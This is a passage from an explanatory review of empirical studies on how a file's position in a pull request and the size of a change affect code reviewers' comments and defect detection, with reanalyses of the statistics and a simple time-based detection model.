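The standard error of the difference is the square root of the total, or about 0.56. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, and this one is only 1.15 times as large, with a p-value of about 0.25. The calculation treats the two results as independent, although both come from the same people. Correcting for this raises the standard error to about 0.58 and slightly weakens the evidence for a difference.

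File position may well affect detection of the missing break as much as it affects detection of the corner-case defect. The confidence interval for the missing break runs from a 10-point advantage for the last position to a 28-point advantage for the first, which includes both zero and the 25-point drop seen for the corner-case defect.

The experiment was too small to settle whether file position affects detection of the missing break. If the true detection rates were the observed 52% and 43%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take more than 900 participants. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed at least 92 participants to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. However, a simple comparison of two equal groups with detection rates of 50% and 60%, which corresponds to that odds ratio, would need about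 770. The researchers entered part of the calculation by hand, which may explain the low figure.

Even a clear difference between the two defects wouldn't show that mental effort caused it. The corner-case defect is in the first half of its file, and the missing `break` is near the end. The files also serve different purposes. And if difficulty is measured by how often people miss a defect, these two were equally difficult. A proper test of the explanation would use several defects of each kind, placed at different points in their files. It would need about 630 participants just to detect a difference as large as the one observed here.

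### Time on screen

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last file for 6.09, or 29% less. The difference was significant overall (p = 0.002) and within each group (p = 0.022 and 0.031). The two groups saw the files in opposite positions, so the difference can't be due to one file being more interesting than the other. The researchers excluded people who reported interruptions of more than ten minutes, since a file can stay on screen while its reader is away.

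If participants had spent all of that time reading, they would have reviewed about 315 lines an hour in the first file and 440 in the last. The real rates were probably higher, because the tool recorded what was on the screen, and part of one file can be visible while the reviewer reads the next. The first file also gets some time because it is on screen when the review opens, while the participant is still working out what the change is for. Some of the 2.5-minute gap may therefore have nothing to do with how carefully people read.

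Fregnan and colleagues found that the total time spent on the review didn't predict detection of either defect. They didn't check whether the participants who found a defect had spent longer on the file that contained it. Shorter reading time on that file could therefore still explain the missed defects, which would fit the evidence that slower reviewers find a larger share. The researchers consider decreasing attention and limited working memory the most likely causes, but they tested neither.

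### What participants believed

After seeing the defects, 72.6% of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner-case defect, and 76.4% said the same about the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues take this as a sign that developers don't know what affects their reviews.

For the corner-case defect, however, most of these people may have been right about themselves. With detection rates of 61% and 36%, and assuming that seeing a file first never makes a defect harder to find, 36% of reviewers would find it in either position, 39% would miss it in either position, and position would decide the outcome for the remaining 25%. The other 75% could truthfully say that position made no difference, which is close to the share who did. Their answers don't show that they knew this, because each participant saw only one of the two orders and couldn't tell which group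 they belonged to. An individual reviewer can barely notice a position effect of this size, which is a reason to distrust reviewers' impressions about whether order matters.

Developers are less sure when asked about their work in general. Rahman and colleagues asked 1,355 developers whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs. Among the 537 who follow alphabetical order, 29% said no, 63% maybe and 8% yes. Among those who use other strategies, 41% said no, 51% maybe and 8% yes. Rahman and colleagues combine the maybe and yes answers and report that 63.9% were concerned or uncertain, but only about 8% said yes.

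### Limits of the sample and the task

Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, 266 don't appear in the analysis. Most of them presumably left before the end. The comparison between the two orders is still fair as long as people dropped out of both groups for the same reasons. The final group sizes of 56 and 50 aren't worrying, but the researchers don't report how many people left each group.

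They also removed anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. This is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it depends on what participants did after seeing the files. It might remove someone who read quickly and found nothing, but never someone who found a defect, since they must have left a remark. The rule therefore raises the detection rates in both groups, and could distort the comparison between them if one order made it easier to find something early.

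Of the 106 remaining participants, 72 described themselves as practising developers and 84 were men. They reviewed human-written code in one language for a fictional shop. Fregnan and colleagues note that other languages or kinds of defect might give different results. They chose five files as a compromise, expecting a weaker effect with fewer files and a stronger one with more. Defects appeared only in the first and fifth positions, so the experiment can't show whether the detection rate falls steadily from file to file, drops after the first file and then stays level, or stays level until the last file and then drops. These patterns would have different consequences for a 30-file pull request.

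### Reanalysis and related experiments

The researchers published their data and materials in an *Artefacts Package* (2022), so anyone can check the results or run the experiment again. The Shape of Code blog post *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalyses the data with both defects in one statistical model. It confirms that participants were much more likely to find the defect in the first file, and estimates that this position helped about as much as three years of Java experience. It finds no significant difference in how often participants found the two defects overall.

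When the outcome is simply found or not found, even a considerable effect explains little of the variation. The 17-point gap between first and last files in the combined counts accounts for only about 3% of it, yet a team that could raise its detection rate from 40% to 57% by moving a file would see a substantial improvement. Shape of Code is therefore right that the model explains almost none of the variation in the results, but misleading when it concludes that the effects must be tiny compared with everything else that influences a reviewer. The low explained variation does mean that position is a poor guide to whether a particular reviewer will find a particular defect.

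Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. Bagirov and colleagues repeated only the part of the original study that counted comments, using reviews from the software company JetBrains. Rahman and colleagues used later bug fixes in project records.

The most similar experiment is an earlier one by Spadini, Bacchelli and colleagues, which Bouraffa and colleagues summarise. In it, 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews, some starting with the test code and others with the production code, which is the code that runs for users. Developers who read the tests first found a larger share of the defects in the tests, and the same share of the defects in the production code as developers who read that first. Reading the production code second therefore did not measurably reduce the share of its defects that developers found, although they had only two files to read, so the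 second file did not come very late in the review.

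## File position and size in project records

Participants in the experiment found fewer defects in the last file than in the first, but they reviewed five short files for an imaginary shop. Project records cover real code and far more reviews. But file names determine the positions, so a file near the top of the list may differ from one near the bottom in many other ways. Researchers have looked at how many comments each file received, in what order reviewers wrote them, and whether a file later needed a bug fix.

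### How comments fall along the list

Fregnan and colleagues collected their 219,476 pull requests, 26,685 of them with comments, from Java projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. For every changed file they recorded its position, its comments, the lines added and deleted, whether it was a test, and how many people had commented on the pull request. They excluded bot comments. They counted only the first comment in each discussion, because a long argument about one line would otherwise make its file look thoroughly reviewed.

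They concentrated on pull requests with two to ten files. Among those with five files, the first files received the most comments and the number fell towards the end of the list. Pull requests of other sizes showed a similar pattern. Spearman's correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203. This measure compares rankings and runs from −1 (later files always have fewer comments) through 0 (no relationship) to 1. The correlation is weak, with position accounting for only about 4% of the variation in the rankings.

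Authors change their pull requests during review, sometimes in response to comments. Fregnan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the first version of each pull request and the comments on it. The correlation was weaker (−0.152) but in the same direction. Bagirov and colleagues also found more comments on earlier files in IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by JetBrains.

### From a coefficient to an odds ratio

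Fregnan and colleagues used a hurdle model to separate the effect of a file's position from other influences, such as whether the file is a test. They chose it because most files receive no comments, which makes ordinary regression a poor fit. The first part of the model estimates the odds that a file receives any comment, and the second estimates how many comments it receives if it has at least one.

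They fitted the model to pull requests with at least three files, all Java, and left out files with 1,000 or more added lines. They also divided each file's position by the number of files, so the last file always has position 1, while the first has position 0.2 in a list of five and 0.1 in a list of ten.

In the first part of the model, the coefficient for position is −0.343. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio:

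*e*^(−0.343) ≈ 0.71

A file one full unit further down the list has 29% lower odds of receiving a comment, but files in the same list are always less than one unit apart because the first position is above zero. In a list of five, the first and last files are 0.8 apart, so the last has 24% lower odds of a comment than the first (odds ratio *e*^(−0.343 × 0.8), or about 0.76).

The published table calls this part of the model the "zero count", but it predicts files with comments rather than files without them. The coefficient for the number of commenters is positive, at 1.142, and more commenters can hardly make a comment less likely. The negative coefficient therefore means that later files are less likely to receive a comment.

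The full set of coefficients also gives probabilities. These are for a file with 50 added lines and no deleted ones, in a list of five:

| Type of file | People commenting on the pull request | Chance of a comment if first | Chance of a comment if last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a test | 1 | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Not a test | 2 | 26.8% | 21.8% |
| Test | 1 | 5.4% | 4.2% |

In project records, a file's position affects its odds of receiving a comment less than the other influences do. A second commenter triples those odds, and being a test file halves them. Moving a file from first to last place lowers them by about as much as removing 40 of its added lines.

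The position coefficient in the second part of the model is −0.187, so among files that receive comments, later ones also receive slightly fewer. With both parts combined, the last of five files gets at most about a third fewer comments than the first. For the first version of each change, the position coefficient in the first part of the model is −0.221 instead of −0.343, and the gap between the first and last files is smaller.

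The p-values for these coefficients, all 0.01 or less, overstate the certainty. The model treats every file as an independent observation, although the files in one pull request share an author and usually a reviewer, and it has no term for differences between projects.

Reviewers could also produce part of the gap by leaving one comment for several instances of a problem. That comment will usually be on the earliest file, even if the reviewer read every file with equal care. Fregnan and colleagues found eight such cases in the 100 pull requests they checked by hand and considered that too few to matter, but they don't say whether all 100 had comments. If they drew the 100 from the full collection, only about 12 would have had comments, and eight of 12 would be a large share.

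### The reanalysis of the comment data

Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, fitted his own model to the same data and found a much steeper decline, with around 16% fewer comments on each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first. Tests received 50% fewer comments than other files, and each additional commenter multiplied the number of comments by 2.4. The model explained 36% of the variation, and Jones regards it as a rough guide.

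Jones included only pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment. He lists the number of commenters, the amount of changed code, whether the file is a test, and how many files come before it as influences. He omits the total number of files, which may explain much of the difference from the original result. A ninth file exists only in a pull request with at least nine files, where the comments are spread over more files.

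An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a project has equal numbers of pull requests of each size from two to nine files, and each pull request receives one comment, on a file chosen at random. Position then makes no difference within any pull request. Yet the first files receive 0.23 comments on average and the ninth files only 0.11, a decline of about 9% per file. The 24% lower odds from the model by Fregnan and colleagues are the safer estimate, because the model divides a file's position by the number of files, which removes most of this problem.

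The two analyses also disagree about the share of the pull requests that received no review comments. Jones reports 69%, but the counts by Fregnan and colleagues imply 88%. Fregnan and colleagues excluded bots, which may account for the difference. The mined data in the *Artefacts Package* could settle the question.

Neither analysis includes feedback that reviewers give outside the code review site. A reader of the blog pointed out that in many companies, a reviewer who finds a pull request too complicated talks to the author in person or by chat. The comments that remain on the site may come from the less skilled reviewers.

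### The order in which reviewers write their comments

Bouraffa and colleagues tried to tell from the timing of comments whether reviewers went down the file list from top to bottom, which a count of comments doesn't show. They used 23,241 pull requests with comments on at least two files, drawn from 50 Java and 50 Python projects. They considered only the first round of review and one reviewer per pull request, since people who have read earlier comments may choose a different starting point.

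A review counted as out of order if the reviewer, at least once, commented on a file above the one they had just commented on. This happened in 10,377 pull requests, or 44.6%. The share rose with the number of files that had comments, and passed half at three files.

The out-of-order group, nearly half of all reviews, can include reviewers who mostly follow the order on the screen, because one step back is enough to put a whole review in it. Reviewers who comment more also have more chances to step back. Suppose each comment after the first has a 10% chance of going back up the list. A review with two comments would then be out of order 10% of the time, and a review with ten comments 61% of the time, even though both reviewers behave the same way.

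If reviewers commented once on each of three files in a random order, five out of six reviews would be out of order, and 80% of those would start with a file other than the first one listed. Bouraffa and colleagues found that 77% of out-of-order reviews with three files did. With ten files, a random order would start elsewhere 90% of the time, but only 49% of the out-of-order reviews did, so even reviewers who depart from the listed order in long reviews often start at the top. Bouraffa and colleagues suspect that reviewers fall back on the default order when there is a lot to read.

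The researchers also checked whether the out-of-order reviews followed some other rule. In 20.6% of them, the reviewer commented on files from the largest change to the smallest, and in 17.6%, from the file most similar to the pull request's description to the least similar. Of those with comments on both tests and other code, 29% covered all the tests first. Some of these matches must be accidental, but the researchers did not estimate how many. When a reviewer comments on just two files in reverse order, the first will have the larger change about half the time by chance. Matches became rare as the number of files grew, which would also happen by chance.

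Reviewers commented on 42.1% of the files in pull requests reviewed out of order, compared with 39.0% in those reviewed in alphabetical order. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that tools should therefore encourage people to leave the default order. But a reviewer who comments on more files is more likely to return to an earlier one, so the out-of-order group would comment on a larger share of files even if the order had no effect on thoroughness. The same reasoning applies to their finding that out-of-order reviews make up only 36% of approvals. Someone who approves a change in the first round probably had few comments to make, and so few chances to go back.

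### Why comments are a poor trace of reading

The order of a reviewer's comments doesn't always show whether they read the files alphabetically. In the online shop, a reviewer might read `Discount.java` and then `Invoice.java`, notice that the two files use different formats for the discount, comment on the second file and go back to comment on the first. The comments are then out of order although the reviewer read the files alphabetically. Another reviewer might read ten files in a different order but comment on only two, which happen to be in alphabetical order.

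A reviewer may also read the whole change once and write comments on a second pass. Bouraffa and colleagues can't rule this out, but think it is rare in demanding reviews because it takes extra effort. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, several developers said they read the change in their own code editor and use the website only to leave comments.

When that survey asked developers directly, 42.4% said they follow alphabetical order and 57.6% said they use another strategy. The most common alternative, chosen by 30% of GitHub users, was to start with the most important files. The abstract describes the 57.6% as developers who find that alphabetical order increases context switching and fatigue, but in the results they are only the share who use a different order. Respondents may also have described how they would like to review rather than how they do. Whichever figure is more accurate,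 a file's position in the list only roughly indicates when a reviewer read it, so studies of list position may underestimate the effect of being read late.

### Later fixes by file position

Comments provide little information about defects that reviewers missed. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues looked for these defects using labels based on later fixes. They began with 939,011 merged pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. Keeping only those with a reviewer and more than one file left 330,343.

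For each file, the researchers listed the pull requests that changed it, in order. They assumed that a review had missed a defect in the file if the next pull request on the list included a bug-fixing commit (a saved set of changes) that touched the file. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix", "error" and "crash" in the message developers write with each commit. The share of files with such a later fix rose from 56.7% at position 1 to 61.5% at position 30.

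This difference of 4.8 percentage points compares only the two ends of the list. Across all files, those with the label had an average position of 8.95 and those without it 8.58. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, is 0.044, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.2 very small. Another reported statistic shows that a randomly chosen file with the label would be further down the list than a randomly chosen file without it about 51% of the time. The result is highly statistically significant only because there are 756,814 files.

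Pull request size accounts for part of even this small difference. Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a 30th, so the comparison is between pull requests of all sizes and large ones. For pull requests with more than 20 files, the average share with the label was just above 59%, and the share at position 30 was only about two percentage points higher.

Rahman and colleagues set out to test whether size alters the effect of position, but their answer addresses only size. The obvious test would be to compare the first and last files within pull requests of the same size.

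### How loose the label is

A later-fix rate of 57% is suspiciously high as a measure of missed defects, because it would mean reviewers missed a defect in more than half of these files. Many of the labels probably have nothing to do with the review.

Developers use the word "fix" for many kinds of changes. Messages such as "fix failing test" and "fix error message wording" contain one or more of the keywords, as does "fixup", which programmers often use for tidying up their own unfinished work before anyone merges it. Rahman and colleagues excluded messages that also mentioned refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or documentation. Two experienced developers then checked 384 commits and agreed with the classification in 97% and 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the keywords find commits that fix something, but not that the previous review should have caught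 the problem.

Suppose one pull request in the online shop introduces a mistake in `Discount.java`, and a second changes an unrelated line in the same file. If a third fixes it, the label attributes the mistake to the second review. Rahman and colleagues also set no time limit, so the fix might come two years later, after the discount rules have changed. They acknowledge that the label is a proxy and can't establish where a defect came from.

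Interpreting the 57% requires knowing what share of all changes in these projects contain a fix. If that share is also about 57%, the next change to any file would contain a fix about that often, however well someone had reviewed the file.

Labels of this kind can also hide a real effect. Suppose reviewers miss a defect in 10% of first files and 14% of last files, and half of the other files get a label for unrelated reasons. Then 55% of first files and 57% of last files would have a label, so a 40% increase in missed defects would appear as a difference of two percentage points. The small effect that Rahman and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a substantial position effect or with none.

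The study also counts only the 756,814 files that a later pull request changed again. Judging by the number of pull requests in each size group, reviewers saw at least 1.7 million files, so the study leaves out at least 55% of them. The omitted files probably had the fewest problems. If none of them had defects, the later-fix rate across all files would be at most 26%.

Leaving them out could also affect the comparison between positions. Central files that many developers work on appear in more pull requests, so they make up more of the sample than files that somebody writes once and leaves alone. If the names of central files tend to put them near the top or the bottom of the list, the sample will contain too many files from that end.

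### The dip at ten files

In the study, the later-fix rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files and above 59% for those with more than 20, but only 35.1% for those with ten. Rahman and colleagues explain this by saying that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones overwhelm them. They warn teams against aiming for exactly ten files.

The reported test statistics suggest a different explanation. The researchers compared 20 size groups with a chi-square test, which adds up how far each group's rate is from the overall rate and gives larger groups more weight. The total was 6,822. A group of *n* files with a rate of 35.1%, when the overall rate is 57.5%, contributes:

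*n* × (0.351 − 0.575)² ÷ (0.575 × 0.425) ≈ 0.205 × *n*

This can't exceed 6,822, so the ten-file group can contain at most about 33,000 files. At that size, it would account for the whole total, and every other group would have to match the overall rate exactly. Pull requests with nine or eleven files could therefore have had a similar dip only if the ten-file group was much smaller.

Even 33,000 files seems low. The study includes 60,964 pull requests with six to nine files, an average of about 15,000 per size. If there were 10,000 pull requests with ten files, and 45% of their files changed again, that group alone would have about 45,000 files that changed again, which is more than the total.

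There is no obvious reason why reviewers would do far better with ten files than with nine or eleven. An error in preparing the data could produce an isolated dip like this, as could one project with thousands of automated ten-file changes. Charting the rate for each project would help to distinguish these causes. Until someone has checked, the dip is no reason to prefer pull requests of around ten files. Apart from the dip, the rates for small and large pull requests are nearly the same.

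The dip also affects the results on position. The files from ten-file pull requests are all at positions 1 to 10, so their low rate lowers the average for those positions but not for later ones. If the dip is an error, so is part of the increase towards position 30.

### Comments in larger pull requests

Rahman and colleagues also used a hurdle model for comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has about half the odds of one in a two-file pull request.

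The drop in each file's odds of receiving a comment as pull requests grow has been described as a dilution of the reviewer's attention. The same drop would be expected if reviewers comment on about the same number of files however long the list is. For example, if a reviewer comments on exactly one file in every pull request, the odds for each file are 1 to 10 with 11 files and 1 to 11 with 12, a drop of 9%. The number of files with comments might stay about the same because reviewers are tired, or because the additional files are renamed or generated and need no comment.

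In the model, files with a later-fix label also had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after allowing for size. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" because the comments did not prevent the later fixes. But complicated files receive more comments and need more repairs, and the defects that reviewers caught never appear among the later fixes. To judge whether comments help, one would have to compare equally difficult files with and without them.

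The paper's discussion connects this gap with position, stating that files near the top receive more comments yet are disproportionately likely to have later bugs. But the paper's figures show the lowest rate of later bugs at position 1, and the 57% it cites for files near the top is the rate for all files in the study. Its comment model doesn't include position.

### What file names have to do with it

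In all of these records, a file's position is related to its contents because developers don't name files and folders at random, and more data won't solve this problem. Many Java projects keep the program in a folder called `main` and its tests in `test`, so the tests come later. Folders called `api`, `common` or `core` often contain code that the rest of the program relies on, and they come before `util` and `web`. A reviewer who commented more on `core` than on `web` might do the same if the list were reversed.

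File names could bias the results in either direction. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that early files may more often be shared code, which changes and breaks more often. This would raise the later-fix rate at the top of the list and hide a position effect. Tests could exaggerate the effect, because messages such as "fix flaky test" would add later-fix labels near the bottom.

Each study dealt with part of this. Fregnan and colleagues allowed for the difference between tests and other files, but not for how central a file is to the program. Rahman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with program code only. However, they selected the code by file extension, which would not have removed tests such as `DiscountTest.java`, because they have the same extension as other code. They also did not allow for how complex a file is or how often it changes.

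Comparing each file with itself could reduce the problem. `Discount.java` comes second in a pull request that also changes `Invoice.java`, and first in one that otherwise changes only the tests, but its name, folder and purpose are the same in both. If it received fewer comments per changed line when it came second, in pull requests with the same number of files, this would be much better evidence of a position effect than a comparison between different files. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a change that includes the invoice code may be harder to review than one that doesn't. But large projects change some files hundreds of times, and the pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues published may well contain enough of these files to try this method.

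## Why later files and larger changes get less attention

Reviewers comment less on later files, and in one experiment they also found fewer defects there. They also seem to read larger changes less carefully. The likely causes are that reviewers comment only once on a problem that recurs in later files, lose attention, can't keep enough code in mind, or run out of time. The remedy depends on the cause. A tired reviewer needs a break, while a reviewer short of time needs more time or a smaller change.

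### Comments made once

Part of the gap in comments may come from reviewers pointing out a recurring problem only once, in the first file where it appears. If this habit explained the whole position effect, reviewers would find as many defects in later files as in earlier ones, and spend as long on them.

Reviewers' habit of commenting only once on a recurring problem may explain part of the gap in comments between earlier and later files, but none of the gap in detection. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, participants found fewer defects in the last file even though the two seeded defects were unrelated, so a remark about one could not cover the other. The habit could also lower the number of comments per file in larger changes, where a problem has more places to recur.

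Later files may get fewer comments partly because reviewers don't repeat a comment they made on an earlier file. If a reviewer points out a problem in one file and the author soon afterwards fixes the same problem in a later file that has no comments, the earlier comment probably covered both. Researchers could estimate the effect of this by excluding such cases and measuring how much of the gap in comments between earlier and later files remains.

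### Attention decrement

Attention decrement is the tendency to pay less attention to items later in a sequence. Fregnan and colleagues take the idea from research on why people best remember the first information they see. They compare a reviewer to a student who memorises a list of terms and struggles with those at the end. The comparison is loose, because people who repeat a list right after studying it usually remember the last few items well, and a reviewer can scroll back to any file.

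If attention fades, a reviewer should find fewer defects of every kind per minute in later files, and should do better after a break. The experiment on file position can't confirm this because participants also had the last file on screen for less time. If a new experiment gave every file the same number of minutes and reviewers still found fewer defects in the last file, lack of time could not be the reason.

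### Working memory

Working memory is the short-term store people use while reasoning, for example to keep track of which earlier word a pronoun refers to. It holds only a few separate items, but people can combine several into one. An experienced developer may remember a familiar routine as a single item, while a beginner has to remember each step.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers may deplete their working memory on the first files. But working memory limits how much a person can keep in mind at once, and a reviewer can often forget a file after finishing it. Working memory should matter most when the reviewer has to relate one file to another, as with the two discount formats in `Discount.java` and `Invoice.java`. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study of object-oriented programs in which defects that required such scattered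 information were hard to find.

If this explanation is right, people with more working memory should find more delocalised defects, and placing related code together should help. It accounts less convincingly for the position effect that Fregnan and colleagues measured, because both defects in their study were visible within a single file.

### The experiment on working memory

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) tested these predictions with 50 people, most of them professional developers. Forty had at least three years of professional experience. Fifteen, all from the same company, took part one at a time in a quiet room, and the rest took part online. Another 42 people started but didn't finish all the reviews, which took a median of 84 minutes in total.

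The participants reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. The first change was always small, with two files, 31 visible lines and three defects. Two large changes of seven files each followed in random order, one with 490 visible lines and nine defects, the other with 233 lines and ten defects. Three of the defects in the large changes were already in the original code, and the researchers seeded the others. Six of the 22 defects were delocalised. Participants had no time limit and were instructed to mark every occurrence of a repeated defect. This instruction should have kept the results from being distorted by reviewers who would otherwise comment on a repeated defect only once.

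Afterwards, 45 of them took a working memory test. They had to remember a series of random letters, solving an arithmetic problem after each one, and scored a point for each letter they recalled correctly, up to 50. The average score was 42.

Participants with higher scores found more of the delocalised defects but no more of the others. Kendall's correlation, which compares rankings much as Spearman's does, was 0.24 for delocalised defects and −0.01 for the rest. The first correlation is narrowly significant (p = 0.019). The researchers expected a positive relationship, so they used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a negative one. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value to 0.037, above the 0.025 threshold required for testing two hypotheses.

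The researchers also built a model of delocalised defects that included review time, reviewing practice and whether the person took part at the company. In that model, people whose memory scores were ten points higher found about 0.9 more of the six delocalised defects, about the same gain as from 40 more minutes of reviewing. For all defects together, only review time had a strong enough influence to stay in the model, and each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect. Some people with high memory scores found few delocalised defects, so a good memory seems to help but not to be enough.

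### The same kind of defect in small and large changes

Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones. This comparison alone is weak because the defects differed. Baum and colleagues therefore also compared one kind of defect, a method call that passes two values in the wrong order. In simplified form:

```java
void columnMoved(int from, int to) { ... }

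columnMoved(toIndex, fromIndex);   // wrong way round
```

To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the call with the definition, which is in another part of the change. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found it. The 490-line change contained two such defects; 19 participants (38%) found one and 16 (32%) found the other.

This is close to the experiment missing from the research on change size, but the defects were similar rather than identical, and everyone reviewed the small change first, when they were least tired. Tiredness probably wasn't the main reason for the drop, because the two defects were about as easy to find when the 490-line change was reviewed last as when it was reviewed second.

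If large changes overload working memory, defect detection should have dropped most among people with low memory scores when they went from the small change to a large one. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, but their group was so small that they could have detected only a big difference. They could not tell whether participants were overloaded or put in less effort than the large changes required.

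### The ordering hypotheses

*On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), by the same researchers, proposed a theory of reading order. According to the theory, reviewers benefit when related parts of a change are next to each other and when information comes before they need it. The experiment tested this by presenting each large change in one of several orders, some that the theory rated best and others that it rated worst. Each participant saw two orders, one for each large change.

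| Comparison | Participants | Median defects found per hour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst order, each file kept whole | 18 | 8.7 against 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Best against worst order, parts of different files mixed | 18 | 9.4 against 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Worst order with files kept whole against worst order with files mixed | 14 | 11.9 against 12.1 | 0.67 |

None of the differences was significant, so all three hypotheses remain undecided. The best order had a considerable advantage when files stayed whole. When parts of different files were mixed, the best order did better than the worst by median but slightly worse by average. The researchers had calculated they needed at least 60 participants for one combined analysis, but they had 50 in three separate groups.

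They also expected a good order to help people with less working memory more. Among the 11 participants with below-median working memory scores who saw whole files in the best and worst orders, the median was 10.1 defects an hour in the best order and 5.3 in the worst (p = 0.054). This fits the prediction, but 11 people are too few to support it. Of all 50 participants, 26 rated the change in the worse order as more complicated, while 13 chose the other one.

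Baum and colleagues note that 23 of 37 dropouts (62%) happened while the person was looking at one of the worst orders. This doesn't suggest that a bad order drives reviewers away, because among those who finished, 64% of the large reviews also used a worst order. Worst orders were this common because one of the three groups saw one in both large reviews.

### Running out of time

A reviewer may also set aside a fixed amount of time for a review, whatever the size of the change. If a change is too large for that time, they can either hurry through all the files, which makes the whole review less thorough, or read carefully from the top and stop when the time is up, which leaves the last files unread.

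Participants in the working-memory experiment spent less time per line on larger changes, averaging about 16 seconds per visible line on the small change, 7 seconds on the 233-line change and 3 seconds on the 490-line change. The two large changes took almost the same time, 27 minutes for the shorter and 24 for the longer. The longer one mostly moved existing code, which is quicker to check, so length is only part of the reason for the faster pace. But the result resembles the one at Lucent, where reviewers spent only slightly more time preparing for longer code.

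Participants also spent less time as the session went on, averaging 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. The drop was smaller among the company's developers, which suggests that motivation was partly responsible.

A reviewer might also stop because they have already found something and feel that they have done their job. The experiment on file position provides some evidence against this, at least for a change of five short files. Of the 60 participants who found the defect in the first file, 26 (43%) also found the one in the last, compared with 16 (35%) of the 46 who missed the first defect.

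Stopping early reduces attention to the last files only if reviewers follow the listed order. According to Bacchelli (2022), reviewers in the 2017 study started with the first file in more than half of the reviews. Almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list, so the list guided them, but they often departed from it.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that fading attention and limited working memory may explain why each file is less likely to receive a comment in a larger pull request. The effect would be the same if reviewers spent a fixed amount of time on each pull request. A log of the minutes spent on each file would help separate these causes, especially if it showed that reviewers never opened some of the files.

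### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker can show whether reviewers read the files on their screen, which a log of those files can't. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* summarises a 2006 eye-tracking experiment by Uwano, who found that some reviewers read all of the code before examining individual lines, a pattern called a scan. People who spent too little time on the scan took longer to find defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic repeated the experiment in 2012 and also found that people who scanned for longer found the defect sooner.

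These results make time pressure a more plausible cause. A reviewer in a hurry may skip the scan, which takes longer in a large change, and then waste time on irrelevant lines. But Uwano's study had only five participants, and better reviewers may both scan for longer and find defects faster. Neither experiment tested the effect of a file's position in a list.

According to Fregnan and colleagues, another eye-tracking study, by Busjahn and colleagues, found that people read code less linearly than ordinary text. This complicates the idea that reviewers go from top to bottom. But the participants read single pieces of code no longer than a screen, so the study doesn't show how reviewers move between files.

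An eye tracker could help distinguish the causes. If reviewers looked at fewer lines in later files, they would probably be running out of time. If they looked at every line for just as long but found fewer defects, the cause would more likely be fading attention or overloaded memory.

### Size and position in one model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the effects of change size and file position might combine. It does not estimate how real reviewers perform.

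Suppose that a reviewer has *T* minutes and that every file is equally long. While reading a file, the reviewer has the same chance of noticing a given defect at every moment until they find it. The rate of noticing is λ (lambda) per minute. The probability of still not having noticed the defect falls by the same proportion every minute, so after *t* minutes it is *e*^(−λ*t*), and the probability of having found it is:

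1 − *e*^(−λ*t*)

The same formula describes a random search in search theory, which Bernard Koopman and other US Navy analysts developed during the Second World War to help find submarines. Here *T* is 60 minutes and λ is 0.1. The last column assumes one defect in each file.

| Review | Minutes per file | Chance of finding a defect | Average over all files | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 files | 10 | 63% | 63% | 3.8 of 6 |
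| 30 files, equal time for each | 2 | 18% | 18% | 5.4 of 30 |
| 30 files in order, stopping after an hour | 10 for the first six, 0 for the others | 63% in the first six, 0% in the others | 13% | 3.8 of 30 |

A reviewer with an hour can't come close to a 63% detection rate on 30 files, because reading each file for 10 minutes would take five hours. The larger the change, the less attention the reviewer can give each file, and the order of the files determines which ones get the most.

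File order matters when a reviewer reads from the top and stops partway, because they can't find defects in files they don't reach. It makes no difference if they give every file equal time. Suppose the 30 files contain six defects, one in each of the last six files. The reviewer who stops partway finds none of them in the original order, but an average of 3.8 if the list is reversed. If every file has one defect, reversing the list changes which defects the reviewer finds, but not how many.

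In this model, spreading the time evenly finds more defects because each additional minute on a file adds less to the chance of finding a defect. The first two minutes give an 18% chance, and the ninth and tenth add 8 percentage points. A reviewer with too little time would find more defects by looking briefly at every file than by studying the first six, provided a brief look is enough to notice anything.

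### How well the model fits the experiments

In the experiment on file position, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. With λ at 0.1, the model predicts detection rates of 58% and 46% for those times. The actual rates, for both defects together, were 57% and 40%. The difference in time could therefore account for about 12 of the 17 percentage points between the first and last files, and the rest could be fading attention or chance. The close match for the first file is a coincidence, since λ was chosen arbitrarily, and time on screen is only a rough measure of reading.

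The formula also fits the drop in the share of defects found between the two large reviews in the working-memory experiment. Participants found 39% of the defects in their first large review, which took 30 minutes. If they had noticed defects at the same rate in the second, which took 21 minutes, they would have found 29%. They found 31%, so the shorter time explains the whole drop, with no sign that participants noticed less per minute as the session went on.

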